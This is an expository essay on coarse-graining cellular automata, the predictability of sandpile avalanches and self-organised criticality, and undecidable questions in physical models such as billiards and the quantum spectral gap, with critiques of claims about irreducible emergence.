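A projection can lose two kinds of detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail irrelevant if it makes no difference to the original automaton in the long run. For example, when Rule 146 runs on blocks of six cells, the differences within two pairs of block states disappear after a few steps. Merging each pair leaves a coarse automaton with 62 states instead of 64, which still reproduces all of Rule 146's long-term behaviour. With blocks of 11 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 652 of the 2,048 states. But an automaton that reproduces all the long-term behaviour of a complex one is just as complex.

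A detail is relevant if it affects later cells, even though the projection hides the effect. In the reduction to Rule 128, a change inside a white block can affect an ever wider region of the original row. The coarse row stays the same because the change doesn't alter which blocks are solid black. A coarse-graining can turn a complex rule into a simple one only by discarding relevant detail.

A detail is "relevant" here if it affects the cells' later states, even if it doesn't matter to the person asking. Rule 184 is a simple model of single-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and recorded only whether each block held zero, one or two cars. Over two steps, one car passes from a block to the next if the first block has a car and the next one is not full. Otherwise none does.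 The positions of the cars within the blocks don't affect this, although they do affect which cells are occupied later. The row of counts therefore loses the exact positions but shows where the traffic jams are, which is probably what a driver wants to know.

### What 240 out of 256 shows

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, though some of the coarse-grained versions needed more than two colours. These rules came from all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from automata that settle into a uniform state to those with random-looking patterns or interacting particles. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Among the reductions from one elementary rule to another, they found none that turned a simple rule into a complex one. They concluded that computational irreducibility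 is not a good measure of physical complexity.

Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced Rule 110, the only elementary rule they knew to be universal, to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. They grouped the cells into blocks of five, then projected the block 01010 to black and the other 31 blocks to white. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row. After one coarse step, every coarse cell is white and stays white.

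This satisfies the commuting condition, but it predicts only that one block will not come back, whatever program Rule 110 is running. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), acknowledged that the result is trivial and looked for better ones. They found that a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, reduces to one with four colours in which no cell ever changes, if they filled the unused entries of its rule table suitably. The coarse version captures three kinds of persistent structure but none of the more complicated activity. They also described a combined automaton in which each cell has a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Keeping only the digits gives a simple coarse rule, but the digits never depended on the letters.

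The figure of 240 is also less impressive than it looks. Song and Grochow (2020) point out in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that a rule reduces to Rule 0 exactly when some block can never appear after the first coarse step. Of the 256 elementary rules, 226 have such a missing block at some size, so they must all have a trivial reduction like Rule 110's. The remaining 30 can produce every block. Fourteen of these are additive rules such as 90 and 150, or their negatives, and additive rules reduce to themselves. These two groups account for all 240 successes, and the other 16 rules are the failures.

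Rule 30 shows why those 16 have no missing blocks. Its formula adds the left neighbour to the other terms, so changing that neighbour always changes the result. We can therefore find a row that leads to any given block by choosing the two rightmost cells freely and working leftwards, picking each further cell to give the required result. In each of the 16 rules, changing a particular outer neighbour always changes the result. So none of them can reduce to Rule 0 at any block size, though they might reduce to something else.

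Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost all automata have coarse-grainings at large enough scales. The rule table for blocks grows rapidly with block size, but the original rule still determines every entry, so the table is highly regular. At a block size of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a projection onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. They also tested random automata with various numbers of colours and found that the share with missing blocks approaches 100% as the blocks get larger, but a missing block guarantees only a reduction to Rule 0. Their experiments with projections that make half of all states black are better evidence, because they exclude that easy reduction. In those experiments, coarse-graining became more likely to succeed as the rule tables became more compressible, but the tables were artificially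 generated, and the general claim remains unproved.

### The remaining rules

Later researchers searched larger blocks. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the ratio of rules with a coarse-grained version to rules without one rises strongly with block size. Dzwinel and Magiera (2015), in *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, claimed that some elementary rules are irreducible. They use "irreducible" to mean that a rule has no coarse-grained version, which is different from having no shortcut.

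Song and Grochow looked for reductions from one elementary rule to another. Their algorithm colours one block state at a time and abandons a projection as soon as it finds a contradiction. For example, suppose we try to reduce Rule 196 to Rule 192 with blocks of two cells, making 00 white and 01 black. For the three blocks 00, 01 and 00, two steps of Rule 196 leave 01 in the middle, which is black, but Rule 192 makes the middle cell white. The algorithm can therefore reject all four projections that start with these two choices.

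This let them search all block sizes up to seven on a laptop, although there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections at size seven. They found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells and many of them to Rule 0. They still found no reductions for 20 rules. Four of these (37, 91, 164 and 218) were among the 240 that Israeli and Goldenfeld had already coarse-grained, and the others were the same 16 as before. Song and Grochow cite Dzwinel and Magiera's paper but still consider it an open question whether those 16 have any coarse-grainings. A search that finds none can't settle the question, because a larger block might work.

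Rule 30 would still be predictable in some respects even if someone proved that it has no coarse-graining. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each cell in the starting row. The left neighbour is then equally likely to be black or white whatever the other two cells are, so the new cell is too. The same reasoning shows that the cells of the new row are independent of one another. Every later row is therefore also equivalent to a row of fair coin tosses, and each cell has a 50% chance of being black after a million steps. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) describes another kind of regularity, a nested structure on the right side of the pattern that grows from a single black cell.

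### Predictable in what respect?

Predictability belongs to a question about a system, not to the system as a whole. The same rules can give rise to easy and hard questions:

| System | Question with a quick answer | Question without a known quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146 | Will this block be solid black after 300 steps? | What colour will this cell be after 300 steps? |
| Rule 110 | Will the block 01010 appear after the start? | Will the program in the starting row ever stop? |
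| Rule 30 | How likely is a cell to be black, given a random start? | What is the millionth cell of the centre column, given a single black cell? |
| Air in an office | What is the pressure? | Where will this molecule be in a minute? |

The question about programs in Rule 110 is undecidable, while the question about a cell's colour in Rule 146 is at worst irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld blur this difference in their 2006 paper by using the two terms interchangeably.

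Some accounts of Israeli and Goldenfeld's work draw too strong a conclusion. Francois, in *About Coarse Graining by elimination of relevant degrees of freedom*, criticises reports that presented it as a way to escape unpredictability, but does not blame Israeli and Goldenfeld for them. Sornette and Osorio write that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" at the right scale, but the simple version they have in mind can only be something like Rule 0. According to *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), irreducibility is not absolute and reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables. But the gas law describes a gas as a whole and doesn't make it any easier to follow a molecule. Similarly, better variables would not remove the limits on predicting what an arbitrary program in Rule 110 will do.

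A useful coarse-graining must keep states separate if they give different answers to the question. It must also retain enough information to determine its own future, and its rule must be easier to predict than the original. The traffic model meets all these requirements for questions about jams. Rule 110 also has a coarse-graining with 63 colours, which retains all of its long-term behaviour but is no easier to predict. The reduction to Rule 0 is easy to predict but merges almost everything. No coarse-graining can both preserve the answer to whether a program stops and make it computable in every case, since that would solve an undecidable problem.

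An approximate coarse rule may preserve more of what matters than an exact one. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney allow a coarse rule to make occasional mistakes. Their example is Rule 186, which reduces exactly to Rule 128 with blocks of two cells, but Rule 128 captures only some triangles that soon disappear. Rule 170, which moves the whole row one cell to the left at each step, is an inexact match that captures the diagonal stripes that persist. The approximation works because Rules 170 and 186 differ in only one of their eight entries.

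Weeks and colleagues judge a coarse-graining by the mutual information between the coarse and the original rows. Rule 0 scores zero on this measure once its row has turned white, because a row that is always white gives no information. But a coarse-graining can score high without preserving the information someone needs. In Rule 110, for example, it could track the regular background closely and miss the particles, which carry out the computation.

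## What does self-organised criticality show about prediction?

Earthquakes are harder to predict than traffic jams in Rule 184, which are easy to predict from the number of cars in each block. Earthquakes come in all sizes, and the lack of a typical size led many physicists to think that large ones come without warning. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed the sandpile model, a simple cellular automaton that behaves similarly. It became the standard example of self-organised criticality, the tendency of some driven systems to settle, without tuning, into a state where disturbances of all sizes occur.

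### Topplings and avalanches

Each cell of a square grid holds some grains of sand. A cell with four or more grains topples, which moves one grain to each of its four neighbours. Those neighbours may then topple too, and the whole chain of topplings is called an avalanche. Grains that cross the edge are lost, so every avalanche on a finite grid eventually stops.

The table traces a small avalanche from Dhar's *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models*, with heights counted from zero. A new grain has just landed on the third cell of the second row.

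| Row | New grain lands | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 1 3 2 | 3 1 4 2 | 3 2 0 4 | 3 2 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 3 0 4 | 1 3 2 0 | 1 3 2 1 |
| 3 | 3 0 1 1 | 3 0 2 1 | 3 0 2 2 | 3 0 2 2 |
| 4 | 2 0 2 3 | 2 0 2 3 | 2 0 2 3 | 2 0 2 3 |

Four cells topple in three steps, and four grains leave the grid.

The next grain lands on a random cell, but only after the avalanche has ended. Physicists call this slow driving. Most new grains stay where they land when the pile holds little sand, but when it holds a lot, avalanches carry sand over the edge. The pile therefore fills or drains until gains and losses balance, so nobody has to set the amount of sand, but an ordinary critical point requires the temperature or some other quantity to have exactly the right value. Some physicists object that slow driving is itself a kind of tuning. Dhar thinks it is natural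 enough, since it is easy to arrange in an experiment and common in nature.

In simulations of this balanced state, avalanche sizes follow a power law. Multiplying the size by ten always divides the frequency by the same number, until the avalanches become too large for the grid. Dhar gives a simple reason to expect large avalanches. Every grain must eventually leave over the edge, which takes on the order of L moves or more on a grid L cells wide. Each new grain must therefore cause, on average, a number of topplings that grows with L, which would be impossible if large avalanches were too rare.

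This argument doesn't quite establish a power law, because many tiny slides and an occasional giant one could produce the same average. Real sand seems to behave like that. Its slope slowly steepens by a couple of degrees, and then, at nearly regular intervals, one big avalanche flattens it again. Piles of long-grain rice do show self-organised criticality, so the shape of the grains appears to matter.

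### Predicting the exact outcome

A complete model of the sandpile is easy to write down, since it needs only the toppling rule, the starting heights and a list of the cells where new grains land. One can then ask exactly which pile will result, or only how often avalanches of a given size occur.

Moore and Nilsson studied the first task in *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles*. Simulation always works and takes polynomial time, because a d-dimensional grid with l cells per side settles after at most on the order of l^(d+2) topplings. Whether there is a shortcut depends on the number of dimensions.

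In one dimension, a cell topples when it has two grains, and sends one to each side. Here is their example, with all unstable cells toppling at once:

```
0111121110
0111202110
0112020210
0120202020
0202020201
1020202011
1102020111
1110201111
1111011111
```

The disturbance spreads outwards, fills the empty cells at positions 1 and 10, and comes back to leave a single empty cell at position 5. Moore and Nilsson can find that position without running the avalanche. A toppling moves one grain a step to the left and another a step to the right, so the sum of the positions of all the grains never changes. Compared with a row of ones, the starting row has an extra grain at 6 and lacks grains at 1 and 10. The final row lacks only a grain at some position z. Therefore 6 − 1 − 10 = −z, and

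$$z = 1 + 10 - 6 = 5$$

The number of topplings is just as easy to find. Each toppling at position x raises the sum of the squared positions by (x − 1)² + (x + 1)² − 2x² = 2. The whole avalanche raises this sum by 1² + 10² − 6² − 5² = 40, so there were 20 topplings.

If a row has several 2s, one can apply the same sum to each in turn, because the order of the topplings never affects the final pile. For a row of n cells, this takes on the order of n log n steps. Moore and Nilsson also found a parallel method that takes on the order of log³ n steps, which puts the problem in NC. *Sandpile Prediction on Undirected Graphs* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the work on a single processor to the order of n steps. By comparison, simulating a row of a thousand 2s takes about 84 million topplings.

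In three dimensions, where a cell has six neighbours and topples at six grains, Moore and Nilsson showed how to build logic circuits out of sand:

- **Wire:** a line of cells with five grains each. When one cell topples, the next receives its sixth grain and topples as well. A toppling wire means "true" and a quiet one means "false". Like a fuse, it works only once.
- **OR gate:** a cell with five grains where three wires meet. A signal on either incoming wire makes it topple.
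- **AND gate:** a meeting point with only four grains, so both signals must arrive.
- **Diode:** an OR gate joined to an AND gate, which stops signals from running backwards.

Wires can pass over one another in three dimensions, so any circuit of AND and OR gates can be built in a large enough sandpile. Finding the output of such a circuit is P-complete, so predicting the sandpile is too.

### The unsettled two-dimensional case

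Nobody knows how hard it is to predict the original two-dimensional sandpile model. Building arbitrary circuits on a flat grid requires wires to cross, and circuits of AND and OR gates without crossings can be evaluated quickly in parallel. Gajardo and Goles proved that two toppling wires can't cross on the standard grid without interfering with each other, but their proof covers only this simple kind of signal, so a cleverer way of encoding information might still work. Formenti and Perrot (2019) report in *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* that crossings become possible, and prediction becomes P-complete, if each cell also sends grains to the cells two places away.

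Researchers have looked for ways to make signals cross in two-dimensional sandpiles. *Timed Prediction Problem for Sandpile Models* (Concha-Vega and Perrot, 2025) studies whether a cell topples at one exact time, so that a signal could count as true only if it meets a deadline. This problem is P-complete for several neighbourhoods, but the paper proves that even timed signals can't cross on the standard grid. *Non-Uniform and Weighted Crossing Gates in Two-Dimensional Sandpiles* (Concha-Vega, Loubière and Perrot, 2026) studies sandpiles whose cells can send more grains in some directions than in others. This makes crossings possible when cells have eight neighbours, but not when they have four.

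Timing did solve a closely related problem. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026), in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete*, studied an automaton in which each cell adopts the majority colour of its four neighbours, or keeps its own colour in a tie. Moore had conjectured in 1997 that a fast parallel method could predict this automaton in two dimensions. With help from AI agents, they proved that predicting it is P-complete, so no such method exists unless P and NC are equal. Their circuits send a signal along the wire for both true and false, with false arriving two steps later, and signals encoded this way can cross.

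The trick doesn't transfer easily to the sandpile. If the order of topplings has no effect on which cells eventually topple, a late signal sets off the same cells as an early one. Formenti and Perrot had pointed out that this is an obstacle to any crossing that relies on delays. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson still listed the prediction problem for the two-dimensional sandpile as open in October 2026. The problem could be in NC, P-complete or, if P and NC differ, neither.

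Moore and Nilsson ask how much the hardness of the worst cases matters to physicists, who mostly care about averages. They still think it reveals something basic, that the system is "highly contingent on its own history". But their proof doesn't establish that prediction is hard for the states a self-organised pile visits. The cells around their circuits are empty, and a self-organised pile never contains two empty cells side by side, because a cell can become empty only by toppling, which puts a grain on its neighbour.

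### Exact averages and unproved exponents

Once a sandpile has settled into its long-run behaviour, it visits only "recurrent" states, all of which are equally likely. Dhar's exact results concern these states.

A row of nine cells is small enough to check by hand. In one dimension, the recurrent states are those with at most one empty cell, so there are ten of them: the full row of ones and the nine rows with a single gap. Suppose a grain lands on the middle cell. If the row is full, the middle cell topples five times. If the middle cell is the gap, the grain fills it and nothing topples. In the other eight states, the middle cell topples once for each cell of distance between it and the gap. The average is

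$$\frac{5 + 0 + 2(1 + 2 + 3 + 4)}{10} = 2.5$$

Dhar's method gives the same number without listing any states. In the long run, each cell must gain as many grains as it loses. If Gᵢ is the expected number of topplings at cell i, the cell loses 2Gᵢ grains and gains one for each toppling of a neighbour, plus the new grain if it lands there:

$$2G_i = G_{i-1} + G_{i+1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

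With G = 0 just outside the row, the solution rises in steps of a half from 0.5 at the first cell to 2.5 in the middle, then falls. The actual number of topplings in the middle can be anything from 0 to 5.

The same balance gives exact averages on grids in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the expected number of topplings at distance r from the new grain is roughly proportional to log(L/r). One grain's influence therefore declines slowly with distance and reaches across the pile.

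The full distribution of sizes is a much harder problem. In 1996 Priezzhev, Ktitarev and Ivashkevich predicted that an avalanche in two dimensions covers exactly n cells with a probability proportional to n^(−5/4). The chance that it covers at least n cells would then fall as n^(−1/4), so multiplying n by 10,000 would make such avalanches only ten times rarer. But they assumed that an avalanche consists of waves, each smaller than the one before and inside it. *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (Bou-Rabee, 2026) reports that in later simulations, a wave was more often larger than the one before. Other simulations suggest that no single exponent describes the total number of topplings, as opposed to the number of cells that topple.

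In 2026 Bou-Rabee, working with several OpenAI models, found the first proof that avalanches on an infinite two-dimensional grid end. He also proved an upper bound on the probability that an avalanche travels further than M cells. This bound shrinks only as a negative power of log M, which is slower than the M^(−1/2) implied by the 1996 prediction. Mathematicians know more about some other dimensions, including the exponents in five or more dimensions, but the power law in two dimensions still rests on simulations and informal arguments.

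### Seeing a large avalanche coming

A forecaster must know where the next grain will land to calculate the next avalanche exactly. Someone who sees only the present pile can at best say whether a large avalanche is likely.

Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, tested such forecasts on the Manna model, a variant in which a cell topples at two grains and sends each to a randomly chosen neighbour. Because of this randomness, even knowing every cell's grain count and where the next grain will land isn't enough to determine the outcome. On a grid of 128 × 128 cells, they counted an avalanche as extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings. A test run of 500 million steps produced 1,309 extreme avalanches.

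Orzechowski and colleagues scored each forecast by how often it rated a state just before an extreme avalanche as riskier than a randomly chosen quiet state. Guessing would score 0.5, and counting the grains scored 0.95 to 0.97, depending on the size of the grid. To test whether the arrangement of the grains also matters, they compared only states with the same number of grains. A single number measuring the contrast between the centre of the pile and its edges then scored 0.92 to 0.97. They hypothesise that an avalanche in an overloaded centre can grow larger because it has further to go before it loses sand at the edge.

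The table gives the errors for forecasts from the number of grains, from both numbers together, and from a neural network trained on images of the whole pile. The error is the share of extreme avalanches the forecast misses plus the share of quiet states that cause a false alarm.

| Width of grid | Number of grains | Grains and contrast | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.228 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
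| 64 | 0.191 | 0.075 | 0.066 |
| 128 | 0.170 | 0.059 | 0.061 |

On the largest grid, two numbers predict about as well as a network that receives all 16,384 cells. They are a very successful coarse-graining for one question, although the network also detects some structure that the contrast misses.

The forecasts would be less useful in practice than these scores suggest, because extreme avalanches are rare. On the largest grid, only about one state in 380,000 comes just before one. A forecaster who predicted every extreme avalanche and raised false alarms for only 1% of the other states would still raise about 3,800 false alarms for each correct alarm. The forecasts can identify piles at higher risk, but most of those piles have no extreme avalanche at the next step.

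Successful prediction in the Manna model also doesn't guarantee success in other models. *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (Shah, 2025) reports that earlier studies failed to find the same predictability in the original model of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld. In the sandpile Shah studied, where grains only move downwards, forecasts based on the amount of excess sand had some value on small grids but lost all of it as the grid grew.

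Another method stayed useful at every size that Shah tested. The forecaster switches the alarm off for a while after a large avalanche, because the avalanche has drained the area it passed through. This works only for a narrow strip of the pile. When Shah applied it to the whole grid, avalanches in distant places obscured the pattern, and the method beat guessing by only about one percentage point.

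Some evidence also comes from real piles. *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008) describes a two-dimensional pile in which the experimenters knew the position of every grain. Large avalanches were not correlated with one another, but detectable changes in the pile's internal structure came before them. A power law therefore does not prove that warning signs are absent.

### Large effects without new laws

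In the original sandpile model, anyone with the starting heights and the list of landing places can derive every avalanche exactly. From the outside, the pile might still look like a source of irreducible novelty because it can turn small differences into large ones. It can stay quiet for a long time and then collapse after one more grain that seems no different from the others. Random landing places do add information, but that information comes from outside the pile, like the mutations in Chaitin's model of evolution, so it belongs in the complete model.

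Criticality is also not a sign of intrinsic emergence in Crutchfield's functional sense. Avalanches affect the pile by removing sand, but each cell responds only to its own grains, and nothing in the pile uses the size or shape of an avalanche.

### Does intelligence need a critical state?

A critical state might still be useful to a system that processes information. Signals soon die out in a rigid system, and a chaotic system scrambles them. The computer scientist Christopher Langton proposed that complex behaviour occurs at the "edge of chaos" between these extremes. Formenti and Perrot use the difficulty of prediction to make this intuition precise, since a system that is P-complete to predict can carry out general computations.

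Langton classified cellular automaton rules by λ, the share of entries in a rule's table that don't lead to a chosen "quiet" state. If white is the quiet state, λ is the share of entries that produce black. Langton expected useful computation near the values of λ where typical rules change from orderly to chaotic behaviour.

λ is a crude guide to the behaviour of a single rule. Rules 15, 30, 54 and 90 all have four black entries out of eight, so they share a λ of one half, but their behaviour ranges from trivial in Rule 15 to apparently random in Rule 30.

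In 1988 Norman Packard reported that artificial evolution favours the edge of chaos. He used a genetic algorithm to find automata for the majority task, and the successful rules seemed to gather near the transition. Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993, but their rules gathered near λ = ½ instead.

The task itself gives a reason to expect a λ of one half, because it treats black and white alike. If a rule does the same, swapping the colours of a seven-cell pattern also swaps the result. The 128 patterns form 64 such pairs, and exactly one pattern in each pair produces black, so λ is one half whether or not the rule is near chaos. The failed replication removed an important piece of evidence for Langton's idea, but it didn't refute the idea in general, because it concerned only one task and one rough measure.

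In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained separate language models on different elementary cellular automata, then tested them on reasoning problems and chess moves. Models trained on complex rules generally did better than those trained on uniform or periodic ones, and models trained on highly chaotic rules often did poorly too. This fits the finding that models can extract more structure from Rule 54 than from Rule 15 or a long run of Rule 30. But it is evidence about what makes good training data, and a network can learn from data at the edge of chaos without being in a critical state itself.

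For brains, the best-known evidence comes from avalanches of a different kind. In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex and found that their sizes followed a power law. A branching process is a simple model of such bursts. If each active site sets off σ others on average, and σ is below 1, the expected size of a burst is

$$1 + \sigma + \sigma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \sigma}$$

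This is 10 sites for σ = 0.9 and 100 for σ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as σ approaches the critical value of 1. Near that value, a signal can travel far without activating every site at once.

Critics, including Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe, have shown that systems away from any critical point can also produce power laws, so the sizes of the bursts alone don't establish that a network is critical. Even firm evidence of criticality wouldn't show that intelligence depends on it, since a pile of rice can also be critical. A better test would be to move a network away from its critical point, change as little else as possible, and see whether it gets worse at its task. This would resemble the test that suppressed the checkerboard in the density automata.

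## Does nature contain anything no computation could derive?

Avalanches, traffic jams and gliders all follow from a complete model, so none of them is emergent in the irreducible sense. Two better candidates are the questions about physical models that mathematicians and physicists have proved undecidable, and conscious experience, which some philosophers argue even a complete description of a brain's parts would leave out.

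### A particle that runs programs

Chaos alone doesn't put a system beyond computation. In the horseshoe map, a textbook example of chaos, an endless string of digits gives the position of a point, and each step shifts the string by one place. Small errors far down the string eventually reach the front, but someone who knew all the digits could read off the point's position at any later step.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) studied maps that rewrite digits as well as shift them. At each step, the few digits around the point determine what replaces them and which way the string then moves. In one of his examples, 1.10 becomes 0.11 and the string moves one place to the left. The replacement turns …001.100… into …000.110…, and the shift turns it back into …001.100…, so this position never changes. Other positions follow very complicated paths.

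A Turing machine also reads a symbol, rewrites it and moves one place along a tape. Moore's maps can simulate any such machine, and he showed that a single particle bouncing between curved mirrors can carry out the maps. The particle's position encodes the tape's contents, and the mirrors shift the digits by stretching or squeezing distances.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, we could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, finds out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so the predictor can't exist.

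In Moore's system, the particle's motion simulates a program, which stops when the particle enters a certain region. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever get there or whether its path will repeat. Unlike the unpredictability of chaos, this limit remains even if we know the starting point exactly, but it applies only to questions with no time limit. We can still find out where the particle will be after a million bounces by calculating each one.

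Moore's particle moves in three dimensions. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a flat table with fixed walls and one ball is enough for Turing completeness. However, the ball is a single point and some of the walls need infinitely many wiggles, so nobody could build the table. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) extends this line of work to steady flows of an idealised fluid.

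### Magnets and materials

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) found undecidable questions about matter at rest. They studied the Ising lattice, a grid of tiny magnets called spins, each with the value 0 or 1. Interactions between neighbouring spins give each arrangement an energy, and a ground state is an arrangement with the lowest energy.

Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins that perform calculations. If a magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge of a block, the spins along the opposite edge give the result when the block is in its lowest-energy arrangement, or ground state. Gu and colleagues then joined the blocks into an infinite lattice whose successive layers correspond to successive steps of a cellular automaton. The lattice's ground state therefore records every step of the automaton's endless run.

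The magnetisation of the lattice is the share of spins with the value 1. To link this to the automaton, the team added large blocks that fill with 1s when a cell is alive and with 0s when dead. The magnetisation then depends almost entirely on the long-run share of living cells, which is undecidable for automata that can run any program. The team proved similar results for correlations between spins and for the number of arrangements that share the lowest energy. They concluded that microscopic laws alone can't generally yield macroscopic laws about such quantities. Their proof identifies the arrangement with the lowest energy, but it doesn't show that a real magnet would settle into it.

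*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) examines a property that is important to physicists. The spectral gap of a quantum material is the energy needed to raise it from its ground state to the next state up. In a gapped material, this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is. A gapless material can absorb arbitrarily small amounts of energy in the limit of infinite size. The paper constructs a family of square lattices, one for each input n to a universal computer. If the computer stops on input n, the lattice has a gap of at least 1, and if it runs forever, the lattice is gapless.

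The construction has three main ingredients:

- **A record of the computation:** quantum particles can be in several configurations at once, so the ground state can combine every step of a program's run. An extra energy cost applies to the step at which the program stops.
- **Many copies:** the cost for one copy shrinks towards zero as the copy gets longer. The team therefore used a tiling that contains squares of many fixed sizes, each repeated across the lattice, with a copy of the program along one edge of each square. If the program stops, the number of copies that pay the cost grows with the area, so the total energy grows without limit.
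- **A switch:** the lattice also has a separate state with an energy of zero. If the program stops, the computing states lie far above the zero state and leave a gap. If it never stops, they bring a continuous range of energies down to the bottom, and the gap disappears.

| System | Undecidable question | What must be infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's particle | Will it ever enter this region? Does its path repeat? | Time, and the precision of positions |
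| Gu and colleagues' lattice | What is the magnetisation of the ground state? | The lattice |
| Cubitt and colleagues' lattice | Is there a spectral gap? | The size to which the lattice grows |

### What the proofs leave computable

The usual reply is that nothing in a laboratory is infinite. A magnet with N spins has 2ᴺ arrangements, and a program could in principle compare all their energies. The gap of a finite quantum lattice is computable too, because it is the difference between the two lowest eigenvalues of a finite matrix. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), the physicist David Wolpert considers the undecidability results profound but thinks they "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore objects that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Gu and colleagues add that physicists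 understand real materials through ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems.

Infinite models can be useful even if their undecidable properties aren't properties of a real magnet. Cubitt and colleagues' lattices illustrate the difference. Some of them look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a gap of 1 suddenly appears, and no algorithm can calculate the threshold in general. Physicists who simulate small samples and extrapolate can therefore be seriously misled. But an actual sample is either above or below the threshold, and a finite calculation would give its gap. If the threshold were larger than the observable universe, every real sample would behave as if it were gapless, and the infinite limit would be a bad guide to real samples.

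Undecidability also applies only to infinite families of cases. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which. But Cubitt and colleagues also proved that, for any consistent set of mathematical axioms that a program can list, there are particular lattices for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists. The team can't identify these lattices and hasn't shown that any famous open problem about gaps is of this kind.

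Two results from 2026 concern how much the proofs depend on special features of the models. The first deals with edges, because effects at the edges of a sample can close a gap. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) defined the gap for an infinite system with no edges and proved that whether a gap exists is still undecidable. They also found an algorithm whose upper limits on the gap converge to the true value. These limits eventually rule out any proposed gap in a gapless material, but no general method can confirm that a material has a gap or calculate how close the limits have come to the true value. For a much-debated magnet on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons, they showed that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between spins.

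The second result is less favourable to undecidability in nature. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) extended the original proof to chains of particles. Special markers divide each chain into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the program. A segment of w particles has an energy bonus of at most 1/2^(2^w). *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) added a tiny fixed energy penalty to every marker. A penalty of one billionth already exceeds the bonus for five particles, which is at most about one four-billionth. Programs that need longer segments no longer affect the gap, so checking a finite number of short chains is enough to determine whether there is a gap.

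Xu and colleagues report that arbitrarily small changes also affect their own construction. The original two-dimensional lattice may be sturdier because its tiling is rigid, but nobody has proved that its undecidability survives small changes. Real interactions never have exactly the strengths a proof assigns them, so undecidability that disappears after the slightest change is unlikely to matter for a real material.

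### From Gödel's theorem to emergence

Boschetti and Gray, in *Emergence and Computability*, conjecture that some phenomena people call strongly emergent are processes no computer could reproduce. They start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. If a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, some true statements have no proof in it.

Boschetti and Gray imagine adding well-tested laws of physics to the axioms of mathematics. Some further physical laws might then be true but unprovable in the combined system. We would observe such a law without being able to derive it, so it would look novel. It would also seem to have causal power of its own, because we couldn't trace its effects back to the basic laws. They stress that this appearance would be misleading, since the basic laws would still determine everything. They conclude that reduction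 is true but can't fully explain nature, that computer simulations can't reproduce some emergent behaviour, and that ordinary experiments may be unable to detect it.

The argument fails because it equates "unprovable" with "incomputable". Suppose a computer made of gliders in the Game of Life searches through every proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and brings a certain cell to life only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the cell stays dead forever, but by Gödel's second theorem the axioms can't prove this. Yet the game's rules are complete, and anyone can use them to compute the cell's state at any given step. The axioms only fail to prove a statement about the whole endless series of states, each of which is easy to derive.

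A simulation would show the cell dead at every step, and an observer might reasonably accept "this cell stays dead" as an empirical law. A simulation can therefore display this kind of unprovable regularity, contrary to Boschetti and Gray's second conclusion. A process that no computer could simulate would need to have uncomputable individual steps, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect that. Boschetti and Gray acknowledge that whether nature contains such processes is an open question.

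Unprovability is also relative to a set of axioms. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) points out that one can always construct another theory that proves a given unprovable statement. This reply is weaker than it seems, because adding a statement as an axiom doesn't explain why it is true. But it does rule out a statement that is unprovable in every possible theory, which irreducible novelty would require.

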